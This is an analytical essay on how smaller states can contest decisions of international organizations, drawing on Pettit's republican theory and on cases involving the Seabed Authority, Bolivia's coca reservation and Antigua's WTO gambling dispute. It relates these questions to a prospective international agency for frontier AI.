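# How smaller states can contest the decisions of international bodies, and what recourse an international AI agency would owe them

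## What does it mean for a state to contest an international body?

States set up international organizations by treaty to do jobs no government can do alone, such as inspecting nuclear plants across borders. These organizations' decisions affect their member states, and sometimes a government thinks a decision is wrong and looks for someone to hear its case. Bolivia was in that position in 2009. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 UN treaty, required it to abolish coca leaf chewing, a traditional practice among its people, and the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the treaty, held it to that obligation. Bolivia wanted the obligation removed but had far too little influence to achieve this alone.

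To contest a decision, a state needs some chance of changing it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002) that people must be able to challenge a government's decision "with some prospect of success", arguing that the government should amend or drop it. His concern is domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere without controlling that power. The same standard can be applied to states with little change. A speech of protest at the UN General Assembly does not meet it, but a hearing before judges who can set the decision aside may, depending on who has the right to bring the case and how soon an answer comes.

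### Three kinds of complaint

A state may complain about another state. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government that thinks a trading partner has broken the trade rules can ask for a panel to judge the matter. The WTO provides the procedure, but the respondent (the party that has to answer the complaint) is another member.

A state may also have a complaint against the organization itself. For example, the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can formally find that a member has broken its nuclear inspection obligations and report it to the UN Security Council. A government that rejects such a non-compliance finding is in dispute with the Board rather than with another member, so a procedure for comparing the conduct of two members is of little use to it.

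People also complain about international organizations. The World Bank's Inspection Panel takes complaints from people who believe that a Bank-financed project has harmed them, or soon will, because the Bank did not follow its own policies. Their government is often the borrower and may want the project to go ahead.

Treating these as the same makes recourse, meaning any formal channel for getting a decision reconsidered or getting compensation for it, seem more available than it is. A small country's win over a large one at the WTO is evidence that law can restrain a powerful member, but not that anything restrains the organization itself. The Inspection Panel does examine an organization's own conduct, but it exists for affected people, so a government with its own grievance has to look elsewhere.

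Disputes between states and organizations are also "relatively rare", according to Oyarzabal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, who called disputes between organizations and private parties far more common. This could mean that governments settle their differences with organizations through diplomacy, or that they have nowhere to take them.

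### How an organization gets power over its members

An international body's power starts with a treaty. The International Seabed Authority, which has a typical structure, regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. According to the journalist Alexia Russell, 169 countries and the European Union belong to it, while the United States has never joined and keeps what it regards as its right to mine. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, did join. It must exercise effective control over the mining company it sponsors, and it is bound by what the Authority decides about that company. By joining, Nauru consented once to the Authority's later decisions, before anyone knew what they would be.

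Most organizations divide the work among three organs. A plenary of all members, such as the Authority's Assembly, sets general policy and meets rarely. A smaller executive board makes most of the decisions with painful consequences. The Authority's board is its Council of 36 elected states. The lawyer Duncan Currie told RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the Authority could suspend or terminate a company's exploration contracts if it found non-compliance. A secretariat of permanent staff writes the papers and handles the correspondence. It has no vote but has a good deal of influence over what the voting members get to read.

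Smaller states do best in the plenary, where each member usually has one vote and small countries are numerous. They have less influence on boards and councils. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend on financial contributions. The United States holds roughly 16.5 percent of the votes and can block the most important decisions alone, since these need 85 percent. Nauru holds about 0.03 percent. On the UN Security Council, five permanent members each have a veto, while the other ten seats rotate among states for two-year terms. Even the Seabed Authority gives one large state a small advantage, because a 1994 agreement on its rules reserves a Council seat for the state that then had the largest economy, if that state joins and wants the seat.

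So a smaller state can seldom stop an international body from making a decision, while a state with a veto can stop any decision aimed at itself. Pettit distinguishes authorial control, a share in making decisions, from editorial control, the ability to have them amended or rejected. A government with 0.03 percent of the votes has almost no authorial control, so any protection it has must come mostly from editorial control.

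### Why national courts are mostly closed

A person wronged by a government department can usually sue it. Suing an international organization generally fails because the organization has immunity, which means that national courts may not try it or seize its property unless it agrees. Organizations have immunity so that they can act independently, and Article 105 of the UN Charter grants the UN the immunities it needs to do so. If American judges could overrule the World Bank, which has its headquarters in Washington, the United States would have a power over the Bank that no other member had. Small states also benefit from immunity, since few organizations have their headquarters in small states.

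The immunity harms people who have a good claim but no court to hear it. It has gaps. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), for example, the US Supreme Court denied the World Bank's private-lending arm the near-absolute protection it had claimed. But lawyers have mostly looked for a remedy in alternatives to national courts. The International Law Commission (2024) took up the subject in 2022, and the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted a set of draft guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026. The guidelines are recommendations and are still provisional.

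Fife (2026), the diplomat who chaired their drafting, explains in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* that states are to respect immunity, and in return organizations should try to settle their disputes with private parties and provide suitable ways of doing so. If negotiation fails, there should be a court or some "reasonable alternative means", such as arbitration or an administrative tribunal (a standing court, typically for an organization's own staff). An ombudsperson might also be enough. The means must be effective and must not amount to arbitrariness or a denial of justice. The drafters took care not to suggest that an organization must waive its immunity.

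A smaller state gets less out of this than a private claimant does. The guidelines on access to justice cover only private parties. The drafters also added a clause calling for "due regard" to any disparity between an organization and the private party facing it, but the parallel guideline on disputes with states has no such clause. Presumably the drafters thought of states as the organization's equals or superiors, which fits a large state like Germany much better than a small one like Nauru.

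A government cannot take an international organization to the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, because only states can be parties to cases there. It needs a forum that a treaty has already authorized to hear such disputes.

### A case with the organization as respondent

Under the Law of the Sea Convention, member states and mining contractors can bring claims against the International Seabed Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which consists of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Nobody did so for some thirty years. In a June 2026 statement, the International Seabed Authority (2026) described two companies' suits as the first contentious cases against it.

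One of the companies was Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which explores part of the Pacific seabed under Nauru's sponsorship. Its Canadian parent, The Metals Company, had applied to the United States, outside the Authority's system, for permission to mine. In March 2026 the Authority wrote to NORI identifying it as a contractor that needed attention for "possible non-compliance", and it wanted answers to its questions by 31 May. NORI asked for the factual and legal basis of the inquiry and, by its own account, did not get it. Time was short, because the exploration contract ran out on 22 July and the Council was to meet from 13 to 24 July. NORI also objected that the same expert commission was running the inquiry and advising on the contract's extension, and it quoted the Authority's own Secretary-General on the "inherent conflict of interest" in such double roles. It asked the Chamber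 for interim relief, an order suspending the inquiry until judgment.

In ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), Nauru wanted to speak at the interim relief stage, and the Authority asked the judges to withdraw Nauru's invitation for that stage. The order of 18 July records that the judges refused, holding that a sponsoring state's right to take part extends to requests for interim relief. They gave Nauru thirty minutes at the hearing and the Authority thirty more.

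The Authority argued that it had done nothing yet except send a private letter asking for information, and that any harm to NORI would be lost revenue, which money could repair. The judges did not accept this, reasoning that a party that loses its chance to take part while a decision is being made usually cannot get it back. They also found the Authority's promises of fair treatment too general to remove the risk. They unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to give NORI the information it needed to answer meaningfully and in reasonable time. They did not suspend the inquiry.

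Within days the Council extended the contract, for five years according to the Pacific news service PINA. There is little evidence that the lawsuit caused the extension. The Authority had maintained throughout that the extension and the inquiry were separate matters, and Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) attributes the extension to a finding that NORI met all the criteria for renewal. The extension also drew criticism. A channel for contesting decisions benefits whoever is able to use it, which in this case was a mining company with a small state speaking in its support.

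### Appeal, review, arbitration, objection, withdrawal

These words blur in ordinary use, and the differences between them settle what a state can hope to get.

- Appeal: a higher body decides the question again and can put its own answer in place of the first one.
- Review: a body checks whether the decision-maker kept to the law and to fair procedure, and if not, cancels the decision or sends it back.
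- Arbitration: the two sides agree to put their dispute to arbitrators, whom they usually help to choose, and to treat the ruling as binding.
- Objection: a member gives notice within a deadline that it does not accept a decision, which then binds only the others.
- Withdrawal: a member leaves the treaty, usually after a period of notice, and gives up its benefits along with its duties.

NORI's suit is a request for review. The Convention forbids the Chamber to substitute its own discretion for the Authority's, so even if NORI won on every point, the Authority could repeat its inquiry properly and find that NORI had not complied. In an appeal, the judges could have decided that question themselves.

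A state can object or withdraw without a judge, which makes these options attractive to a government with no court to turn to. Bolivia resorted to them after trying to amend the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs. In March 2009, according to Drug Law Reform's *Coca leaf and the UN drugs conventions*, it proposed deleting the treaty's ban on coca chewing, and a coalition led by the United States blocked the amendment by objecting. In June 2011 Bolivia gave notice that it was withdrawing. TNI/WOLA's *Bolivia Withdraws from the UN Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2011), a press release by two groups that follow drug policy, called this the first step of its kind in the history of the UN drug treaties. Bolivia then applied to rejoin with a reservation, a declaration by a joining state that some term of the treaty will not apply to it.

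The other parties could still stop this, but now a third of the 183 parties, or 61 states, had to object within a year. Fifteen did, according to *Bolivia to re-accede to UN drug convention while making exception*, from the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC). The Narcotics Control Board had urged governments to oppose the reservation. According to the advocacy group WOLA, most of the objectors attacked the procedure as invalid and said little against traditional coca use. In January 2013 the United Nations recorded Bolivia's return, with the right to allow traditional chewing and the growing and selling of coca leaf for it (United Nations, 2013).

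Bolivia avoided having to win over its opponents by moving from a procedure in which a modest coalition could stop it to one in which every silent state counted in its favour. It had to spend a year outside the treaty, and it won an exemption only for itself, while the ban remained in place for everyone else. The method would not work for a government that depends on an organization's loans, because it could not leave for a year.

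### Why the question arises for frontier AI

Governments have begun to ask for an international body to oversee frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. OpenAI's founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence" in 2023, but by 2024 many observers expected several overlapping institutions instead, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In September 2026 leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which urged UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The published list of signatories included neither the United States nor China. The same month Singapore, itself a small state, proposed a UN convention on AI safety (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention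 on AI safety*, 2026). The UN General Assembly had already set up a scientific panel and a forum for dialogue in August 2025, UN Today noted. As of December 2026 no international agency had the power to license, inspect or halt frontier AI development. If states create one, most of its members will be in roughly the same position as Nauru at the Seabed Authority, with only the recourse that the founding treaty gives them.

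## What does the republican demand for contestability require?

Republicanism, as philosophers use the word, is a theory of freedom with roots in ancient Rome. Its central claim is that a free person has no master. Early modern republicans applied this to countries as well, arguing that citizens could be free only in a state that no other state had in its power. Philip Pettit has done more than anyone to revive the theory, which shows fairly exactly what a government like Nauru's could demand from an organization that makes decisions about the country.

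### Power that nobody uses

Republicans hold that a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. Their example is a slave whose kind master never gives an unwelcome order. The slave does what he likes only because the master allows it, and the master may change his mind. For Pettit, this is domination even if the master never uses his power, because the slave has no control over it.

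Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, identifies three harms of domination in Pettit's account. First, dominated people lose choices when someone interferes. Second, they live with uncertainty, so they may start trying to please whoever has power over them. Third, they lose standing, which is the harm Pettit gives most weight. People who cannot risk giving offence do not speak freely, and since everybody knows this, nobody has much reason to take what they say seriously.

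A country can be dominated without being threatened. Gädeke imagines a government that drops a plan for free health care and cuts public spending instead because it expects powerful outsiders to disapprove. The outsiders need not have made any threat or even heard of the plan. This makes domination hard to measure. If an organization rarely penalizes its members, it may be restrained or they may be too afraid to test it, and the number of penalties would be low in either case.

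Interference can also occur without domination. In Pettit's example, a man who wants to drink less has someone else lock his whisky cabinet and keep the key. The keyholder interferes when he refuses the man a drink, but the man controls this power because he set up the arrangement and can end it. Republicans therefore do not object to strong international bodies as such. An agency may inspect, fine and forbid without dominating anyone, provided that the states subject to it control how it does so.

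The drinker's case is simpler because only his wishes count. An inspection agency might have 180 member states, and if each could call off its own inspection, inspections would serve no purpose. Taxation would have the same problem if each taxpayer could opt out. Pettit's answer is that the people subject to a power should share control of it equally. None of them can opt out at will, but together they have enough control to keep the power within terms that all of them can accept.

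Good results are no substitute for this control. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit considers whether a state's power over its citizens could be legitimate because of its benefits or merits, but prefers theories that require the state's will not to dominate. He compares three such theories and approves only the one based on control. The kind master fails this test, and so would an expert, well-meaning agency whose members had no control over it.

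### Authors and editors

In a democracy, citizens exercise authorial control mainly by voting. They exercise editorial control when they challenge what their elected government does.

Elections are not enough, because a majority can use them to get its way every time. Someone in a permanent minority has an equal vote but almost no influence over how the government treats her. Editorial control, the power to challenge decisions, lets one person with a good case succeed without persuading a majority. Small states like it for the same reason. Nauru will never have enough votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to carry a decision, but a court should judge its argument regardless of how many votes are behind it.

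Pettit sets two preconditions for contesting a decision. The first is a stock of reasons that all sides accept as relevant, even if they disagree about how much each reason weighs or what the decision should be. In a dispute over a factory inspection, for example, the owner and the inspector may both accept that safety, cost and equal treatment matter, but disagree about whether this inspection was worth its cost. Without some agreement of this kind, the inspector could dismiss a complaint of unequal treatment by saying that equal treatment was irrelevant. The second precondition is transparency. People have to know what the authorities decided, and why, before they can find fault with the decision.

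A treaty provides a start on both, since its members have all agreed to the same purposes and usually to some duty to report. It may not be much of a start, because purposes such as "peace" or "security" are so broad that an international body could claim almost any decision serves them.

When these preconditions hold, people can use three kinds of channel. Reactive channels let them respond to a decision they dislike, such as by going to court. Representative channels let a body speak up for people who would not or could not do so themselves. Regulative channels are checks built into the system, such as an auditor who examines decisions whether or not anyone has complained. Pettit still counts bodies that act on people's behalf as part of democratic control. In a keynote lecture handout, Pettit (2024) lists independent NGOs, inspectorates and citizen assemblies as bodies through which citizens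 can protest indirectly.

NORI's suit against the International Seabed Authority was reactive, as are most of the channels open to states. Reactive channels require money and staff from the complainant, and a country as small as Nauru cannot keep a team of international lawyers waiting for something to go wrong. An auditor who routinely checked every decision would help such a country even if it did nothing.

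The 2024 handout also describes a "standby" form of control, in which citizens are ready to protest against what the government might do. As in the argument about the kind master, a power can matter even when nobody uses it. An unused power to contest can protect people because officials who expect a challenge will be more careful. A tribunal without cases may therefore be working well, or it may be too expensive or too weak for anyone to bother with. To tell which, one has to look at what would happen if a state did bring a case.

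### Can a state be dominated?

Pettit extended this theory from persons to states. His 2010 chapter, *Legitimate International Institutions*, starts from the claim that international agencies can dominate the states they regulate, as states can dominate individuals. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) describes a world in which no people is dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational company.

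One might object that only a state's citizens can suffer domination, because the state itself has no feelings and no life to lead. As Gädeke points out, Pettit himself wrote in *Republicanism* (1997) that the victims must always be individual persons. But groups can do some things that individuals cannot, and can reach conclusions that differ from those of their members. Gädeke draws here on the theory of group agency that Pettit developed with the philosopher Christian List. Suppose a cabinet of three ministers will introduce free health care only if the country can afford it and the hospitals can cope.

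| | Can the country afford it? | Can the hospitals cope? | Introduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second minister | Yes | No | No |
| Third minister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each minister's views are consistent, the majority's are not, because the cabinet would be holding that both conditions are met and also that the plan should not go ahead. To act sensibly, it has to notice the conflict and give up one of those judgments. It may end up introducing free health care because a majority thinks each condition is met, although two of the three ministers oppose it. In that sense the cabinet has a mind of its own, even though it consists only of three ministers and their procedures.

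Gädeke uses this to explain how an outsider can wrong citizens by dominating their state. No citizen can set up a health service alone, for example. If a foreign lender can overrule the cabinet, citizens lose choices that they had only as members of the group, even if they remain completely free in their private lives. This explains why a loss to Nauru is a loss to Nauruans, without treating the state as a person.

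### Why the right to leave is not enough

Pettit thinks an international organization can dominate a state even if the state joined by choice and may leave. A formal right to leave does not protect a state if leaving carries a heavy penalty, because the state then has to put up with whatever the organization decides, just as it would if the treaty had no exit clause. A worker in a town with one employer is in the same position if resigning would mean going hungry. The state's original consent also gives it little protection, because domination is a continuing relation, and a state that consented in 1994 may have no control over the organization today.

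The more a state depends on an international body, the less the right to leave protects it. Bolivia could manage a year outside the drug convention, but a government that needs its next IMF payment to import fuel is not free to leave the IMF. Large states can usually manage without a body, whether they leave it or never join, as the United States has never joined the Seabed Authority. Other members know this and may make concessions to keep them happy. The right to leave is therefore most useful to states that already have other ways of getting what they want. A small state that cannot manage without the body has to rely on contesting its decisions from inside.

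Strong states can dominate weak ones even inside international bodies. Pettit calls this the imbalance problem, and he hopes that weak states can reduce it by forming coalitions.

### Which states may make the demand?

Pettit reserves the claim for states fit to speak for their people, a rule Gädeke traces to Pettit's *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010). A state qualifies if its people effectively control it, through such means as elections and contestation. Oppressive states and states too weak to provide basic services do not qualify. Pettit later relaxed the rule a little. A state without democratic procedures may still qualify if it is effective and does not oppress its people, since its decisions may then roughly match what they would want.

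Pettit wrote that it would be "madness" to treat the independence of an oppressive state as an ideal, because doing so might give a government licence to murder its own citizens. Outside control of such a state may be good on balance if it makes the state's people freer. Yet Pettit also holds that every people, however it is governed, has a claim against domination from outside. Gädeke thinks these positions are inconsistent.

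Gädeke first argues that a people under a dictatorship has no say in particular decisions but could still rise up and take over the state, which Gädeke calls its "constitutive power". Suppose young rebels in a small country overthrow a brutal dictator and set out to build a free state. If the country has a much stronger neighbour, they can do so only as far as that neighbour approves or does not care. The neighbour's power also limited what the people could do before the revolution, so even under the dictator the neighbour dominated the people and not merely their ruler. Gädeke makes the same point about the IMF and other lenders that can demand reforms in return for urgently needed loans. Citizens can protest against these lenders, but they have no prospect of taking them over as they might their own government.

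That leaves Pettit's claim that domination may be worth it if it protects people from their rulers. Gädeke has three replies to this.

- The effects are hard to add up. A repressive government may still defend its people's interests abroad, by keeping the currency stable, for example, and outside pressure can strengthen the very elites who oppress them.
- Somebody has to decide when domination would do more good than harm. If the powerful state decides this for itself, it is already dominating, and its good reasons do not change that.
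- Domination is not a tool that one can pick up for one job and then put down. A single act of interference can be justified under common institutions that keep it in check, but then the state that interferes is not dominating anyone.

The second reply is the most convincing. An organization that could refuse to hear complaints from governments it considered unrepresentative could silence the members it had treated worst. The first part of the argument has a gap. It shows that the people of a dictatorship have a claim against the neighbour, but the dictator would be the one to press it in court, and he may use a victory to strengthen his hold on power.

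Letting unrepresentative states contest decisions is less worrying when they can claim only a review. A dictatorship that appeals against a finding that it hid nuclear material can lose, and should lose if it did hide the material. Hearing its case does not give it a right to be left alone, which is what Pettit feared. There is therefore good reason to let every state subject to a decision contest it, including states that nobody would call representative.

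### Are decisions already open to review?

Democratic control helps to make a state's power over its citizens legitimate, and *Legitimate International Institutions* asks what could do the same for an agency's power over states. If states could already object to most decisions and have them reviewed, they would have most of the protection that republicans want. Showing that they can would take evidence of how organizations work in practice, which a theory of freedom does not provide. In his essay on two-dimensional democracy, Pettit calls himself "no expert" on international institutions and hopes that people with professional knowledge will find his outline useful.

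In *"Globalising Sovereignty"?*, the legal scholar Thomas (2015) tests the assumptions behind Pettit's theory against the practice of international law and institutions to see which may need revising. Most of the examples come from international economic law. This area should suit Pettit's theory, because governments often have trade disputes and have built a system of panels to hear them.

States bring WTO disputes against other members, not against the WTO itself. These disputes therefore provide very little evidence about how states can contest an agency's decisions, even though they resemble routine objection and review.

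The IMF is a better test because it sets terms for its borrowers, which they often resent. Under its founding agreement, the Fund's own Executive Board decides disputes between a member and the Fund about what the agreement means. The member can appeal to the Board of Governors, whose decision is final. A borrower can therefore have its objection reviewed, but only by part of the organization it is complaining about. This review is much less than Pettit's theory requires, because the states with the most votes on the Board have the most control over the decision.

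States do not object routinely, since formal disputes between states and international organizations are rare. An unused channel for objections may still protect states, but this may be true of only some organizations, so each has to be checked separately. It is plausible for the Seabed Authority, because when a company finally sued, the judges took only weeks to order the Authority to follow due process. It is much less plausible for the IMF, where a borrower has no outside judge to go to.

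### Six conditions

Pettit offers no checklist for doing this, so the six conditions below turn his theory into one. Two come directly from him: access, and shared grounds and information, which combines his two preconditions. The other four are inferred from his requirement that control over a power be effective and shared equally by those subject to it. A channel needs all six, because strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another. A fair court, for example, does not help a state that is not allowed to bring a case there. The conditions apply only to editorial control. Whether a state with good recourse also needs an equal part in making the rules is a separate question.

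1. Access. Every state subject to a decision has standing, which is the right to bring a complaint, and can afford to use it. Pettit's channels are for everyone under a power, so a right that only rich members can exercise is not enough. A government with a grievance against an international organization, for example, has no access to the International Court of Justice.

2. Shared grounds and information. The two sides accept some common reasons as relevant, and the state learns what the body decided and on what evidence. NORI's complaint that it never learned the basis of the Seabed Authority's inquiry falls under this condition, since a company in that position cannot tell what it has to disprove.

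3. An independent forum. Someone other than the decision-maker, and free of its influence, hears the complaint. This follows from equal sharing, because a board that judges its own decisions gives the members who dominate the board a second advantage. The 2024 handout supports the inference: Pettit wants impartial experts appointed to specialist authorities and would not have them elected, since elections could give them motives at odds with their role. A borrower that disputes the IMF's reading of its own agreement before the IMF's Executive Board does not have an independent forum.

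4. Timely relief. The state gets an answer, or at least interim relief, while the answer can still make a difference. Control that arrives after the harm is done is not effective, though how quickly it has to arrive depends on the decision. The judges' order in NORI's case came four days before the company's exploration contract was due to run out.

5. An effective remedy. A successful complaint leads the body to change or drop its decision, or to compensate the state if it is too late for that. This is the inference that stays closest to Pettit's own words, since he asks for "some prospect of success" and success has to mean that something changes. A small island that wins a trade case, and gets permission to raise tariffs on American goods, may find that it has only made its own groceries more expensive.

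6. Security of the channel. No powerful state can close the channel, starve it of money or leave its seats empty when it dislikes the results. If one state could do this, all the others would have their recourse by its permission, and they would be back in the position of the slave with the kind master. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panel rulings, until in December 2019 it had too few members left to hear any new ones.

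## Can a small state win at the WTO, and what does winning get it?

A small state can win at the World Trade Organization, even against the United States. Costa Rica won a dispute over American limits on imported underwear in 1997, and the United States let the limits expire the next month. Antigua and Barbuda won a case about online gambling in 2005 but has yet to gain anything from it. The WTO cannot force a member to obey a ruling, so what a small state gets from winning depends mostly on whether the loser chooses to comply.

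WTO members have filed nearly 650 complaints since the organization opened in 1995, all against other members. A government comes closest to contesting an act of the WTO itself when it appeals to have a panel's report corrected, but there is currently nobody to hear appeals.

### How a dispute runs

A dispute begins when the complaining government asks the other for consultations, and they normally have sixty days to settle. Many disputes end here. If the talks fail, the complainant asks the Dispute Settlement Body, where every member has a seat, to set up a panel, usually of three trade specialists from countries outside the dispute. The respondent can refuse the first request but not the second. In November 2026 the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on new American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by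 the United States* (2026).

The panel reads the arguments, holds hearings and reports on whether the respondent broke the rules. Either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which had seven members, three of whom heard each case. They could uphold, modify or reverse the panel's conclusions. The Dispute Settlement Body then adopts the result unless every member objects, which is unlikely because the winner would have to object too. This rule helped small states a great deal, because under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the system before 1995, the losing state could block adoption on its own.

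The loser then gets a "reasonable period" to comply, usually no more than fifteen months. If the two sides disagree about whether it has complied, the original panel decides. If the trade barrier is still in place, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate by suspending obligations it owes the loser, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators set it. Retaliation may not exceed the trade the winner is losing, because its purpose is to bring about compliance rather than to punish.

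WTO panels cannot order interim relief, and they do not award damages for past losses. A government can therefore keep an illegal barrier in place for years, remove it on the last day of its compliance period and owe nothing. By then a small exporter may have gone out of business.

### Antigua against the United States

Antigua and Barbuda is a Caribbean country little larger than Washington, D.C. Its economy was worth just over US$1 billion a year at the time of the Jamaica Observer's *Hurricane Irma sends decade-old US-Antigua dispute back into the spotlight* (2018). The country had built up an internet gambling industry to replace falling tourism income (Antigua.news, 2023), but the United States then shut it out of the world's largest gambling market. Antigua asked for WTO consultations in March 2003.

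Antigua based its case on the General Agreement on Trade in Services, under which each WTO member lists the service markets it will open to foreigners. The United States had listed "other recreational services (except sporting)". Antigua argued that this included gambling. The United States replied that it had never meant to open its gambling market, but both the panel and the Appellate Body agreed with Antigua.

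The United States also defended its laws on grounds of public morals, which the agreement accepts as a reason for restricting trade. In April 2005 the Appellate Body agreed that three federal laws against remote gambling were necessary to protect morals or public order. The United States lost the case solely over a fourth law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, because it had not shown that its ban on remote betting on horse races applied to American companies as well as foreign ones.

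This made Antigua's victory narrower than it looked. The United States could comply by letting foreigners take bets on American horse races, or perhaps by banning remote gambling for everyone, which Antigua accepted might be enough. Either way, most of the market Antigua wanted would have stayed closed.

The United States did neither. Its deadline passed in April 2006, and a second panel found that it had failed to comply. The Dispute Settlement Body adopted that finding in May 2007, according to the chronology in the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. That was four years after Antigua's first request. The United States meanwhile announced that it would take gambling off its list of open services, which the rules allow if a member offers its trading partners something in exchange. The European Union, Japan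 and Canada reached agreements with it by the end of 2007, but Antigua did not.

Antigua asked to suspend obligations worth US$3.443 billion a year, about three times the size of its economy. The WTO arbitrators' decision, *United States* (2007), allowed US$21 million, or 0.6 percent of the claim. The United States had said it was prepared to pay $500,000, according to Education International's *U.S. Faces Penalty in GATS Gambling Dispute* (2008).

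The first two figures differed mostly because they assumed different forms of American compliance. The arbitrators measured Antigua's losses by estimating how much it would have sold if the United States had complied. Antigua assumed that the whole American remote gambling market would be open to it, while the United States assumed that only the market for horse racing bets would be. Two of the three arbitrators found Antigua's assumption unreasonable, because the United States had consistently defended its gambling laws on moral grounds and the Appellate Body had largely accepted that defence. They used the horse racing scenario.

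The third arbitrator disagreed. The United States had acknowledged that opening the whole market would count as compliance, and it had passed up its chance to comply in some other way. Antigua therefore had to guess what compliance would have looked like, and its guess was reasonable. This seems the better argument. The majority gave the United States credit for a minimal form of compliance that it had never adopted. A state that expects this treatment has less reason to comply, because the penalty for refusing is based on the least it could have done to comply.

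### Why the award had so little force

In 2007 the American economy produced US$21 million in less than a minute, so very few Americans would have noticed even if Antigua had used its full allowance every year.

Antigua would have felt the effects of its own retaliation. The rules required it to seek retaliation first in the same sector, but it imported hardly any American entertainment services. Its imports of all American services were worth about US$100 million a year, so in principle it had enough trade to restrict. It considered restricting telecommunications, where its imports were worth only about US$5 million, but concluded that this would cause disruption and higher prices for Antiguans and have no effect on the United States. Restricting travel or transport could have damaged its tourism. The WTO arbitrators accepted that such measures might hurt Antigua, including its low-paid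 workers, without putting any real pressure on the United States.

The arbitrators let Antigua suspend intellectual property rights instead. It could, for example, allow local companies to sell American films and software without paying the owners, up to the annual limit. This remedy suits a small country because its consumers would get cheaper goods, and the losses would fall on American industries with influence in Washington.

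This remedy is also hard to use. Someone has to put a value on each copied film to keep the total below US$21 million, and other countries still have to protect the same copyrights, so an Antiguan company could not simply sell its copies abroad. The United States warned of uncontrolled piracy. Antigua declined to explain how it would stay within the limit, and the arbitrators said they regretted this. After the Dispute Settlement Body authorized the move in January 2013, the United States warned that it might further hurt trade relations, according to CARICOM, the organization of Caribbean states.

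Antigua chose to seek a settlement but had received no payment by January 2025 (Jamaica Observer, 2025). In 2018 its ambassador, Sir Ronald Sanders, put the losses so far at US$315 million, or US$21 million a year for fifteen years. He said that none of the American offers had reached even one percent of the damage. The American ambassador to the WTO, Dennis Shea, replied that Antigua had made "extreme demands" and that the rules did not provide for monetary payments. Antigua complained to the WTO again in December 2023. By early 2025 its officials put the sum at around $500 million, according to Caribbean Life's *Antigua says the US will never repay it*, and the prime minister's chief of staff thought a settlement might take another generation. The United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026, according to Wilkinson's *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet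 gaming* (2026).

Shea was right about the law. Antigua won permission to retaliate, and nobody ordered the United States to pay, though newspapers often write that it owes Antigua this money. But the United States has paid when retaliation would hurt. Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies and in 2009 got permission to retaliate by hundreds of millions of dollars a year, partly by suspending protection for American intellectual property. The United States agreed in 2010 to pay US$147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and in 2014 it paid another US$300 million to end the dispute. Brazil and Antigua had the same legal right, but Brazil's market was large enough for American exporters to worry about losing it.

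A small state can still gain from a ruling in its favour. Costa Rica did not have to retaliate, and the European Union changed its labelling rule after Peru won a case in 2002 about whether its fish could be sold in Europe as sardines. Governments often comply because they want others to comply when they win, or because the barrier was not worth much to them. They are least likely to comply with a small state's win when they care a great deal about the policy, as the United States did about gambling.

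### Who files and who stays away

The United States and the European Union have each filed more than a hundred complaints at the WTO. The least developed countries, a UN category for the world's poorest states, together filed one in the organization's first 25 years. Bangladesh filed it in 2004 against Indian duties on car and industrial batteries. India removed the duties, and the dispute ended without a panel.

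A country may file few complaints because it exports few products, not because it is shut out of the system. One that exports only coffee and cotton will run into fewer illegal barriers than one that exports thousands of products. *Is the Use of the WTO Dispute Settlement System Biased?* (Horn, Mavroidis and Nordström, 1999) estimated how many complaints each country would file if every substantial export flow were equally likely to lead to a dispute. These estimates explained much of the actual pattern. They cannot explain all of it, because an illegal barrier may itself be the reason a country exports little to a market.

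Two other explanations matter more for whether a state can contest a decision. A poor country may lack lawyers and officials who can spot a violation and argue about it for years. Or it may have them but be afraid to file a complaint, because the respondent gives it aid, buys most of its exports or could retaliate in an unrelated matter. Cheap legal help would solve the first problem but do almost nothing about the second.

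The number of complaints a country files cannot show whether fear or a shortage of lawyers holds it back, since either would lead it to file few. Guzman and Simmons (2005), in *Power Plays and Capacity Constraints*, therefore looked at whom countries chose to sue. If fear were the main obstacle, weak countries would pick weak opponents. If the main obstacle were a shortage of lawyers, poor countries would use their few cases mostly against big economies, because a win is worth most in the largest markets. They found that the evidence fitted a shortage of lawyers much better than fear.

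The design covers only countries that filed, so it misses any government too frightened to sue. Bown (2005), in *Participation in WTO Dispute Settlement*, took trade barriers that had led to disputes, identified the countries whose exports they affected, and asked which of those countries took part. Poor and small countries were less likely to do so, as were countries that relied on the respondent for aid or had little power to retaliate against it. This suggests that dependence keeps some governments from taking part, even if it does not steer those that file towards weaker opponents.

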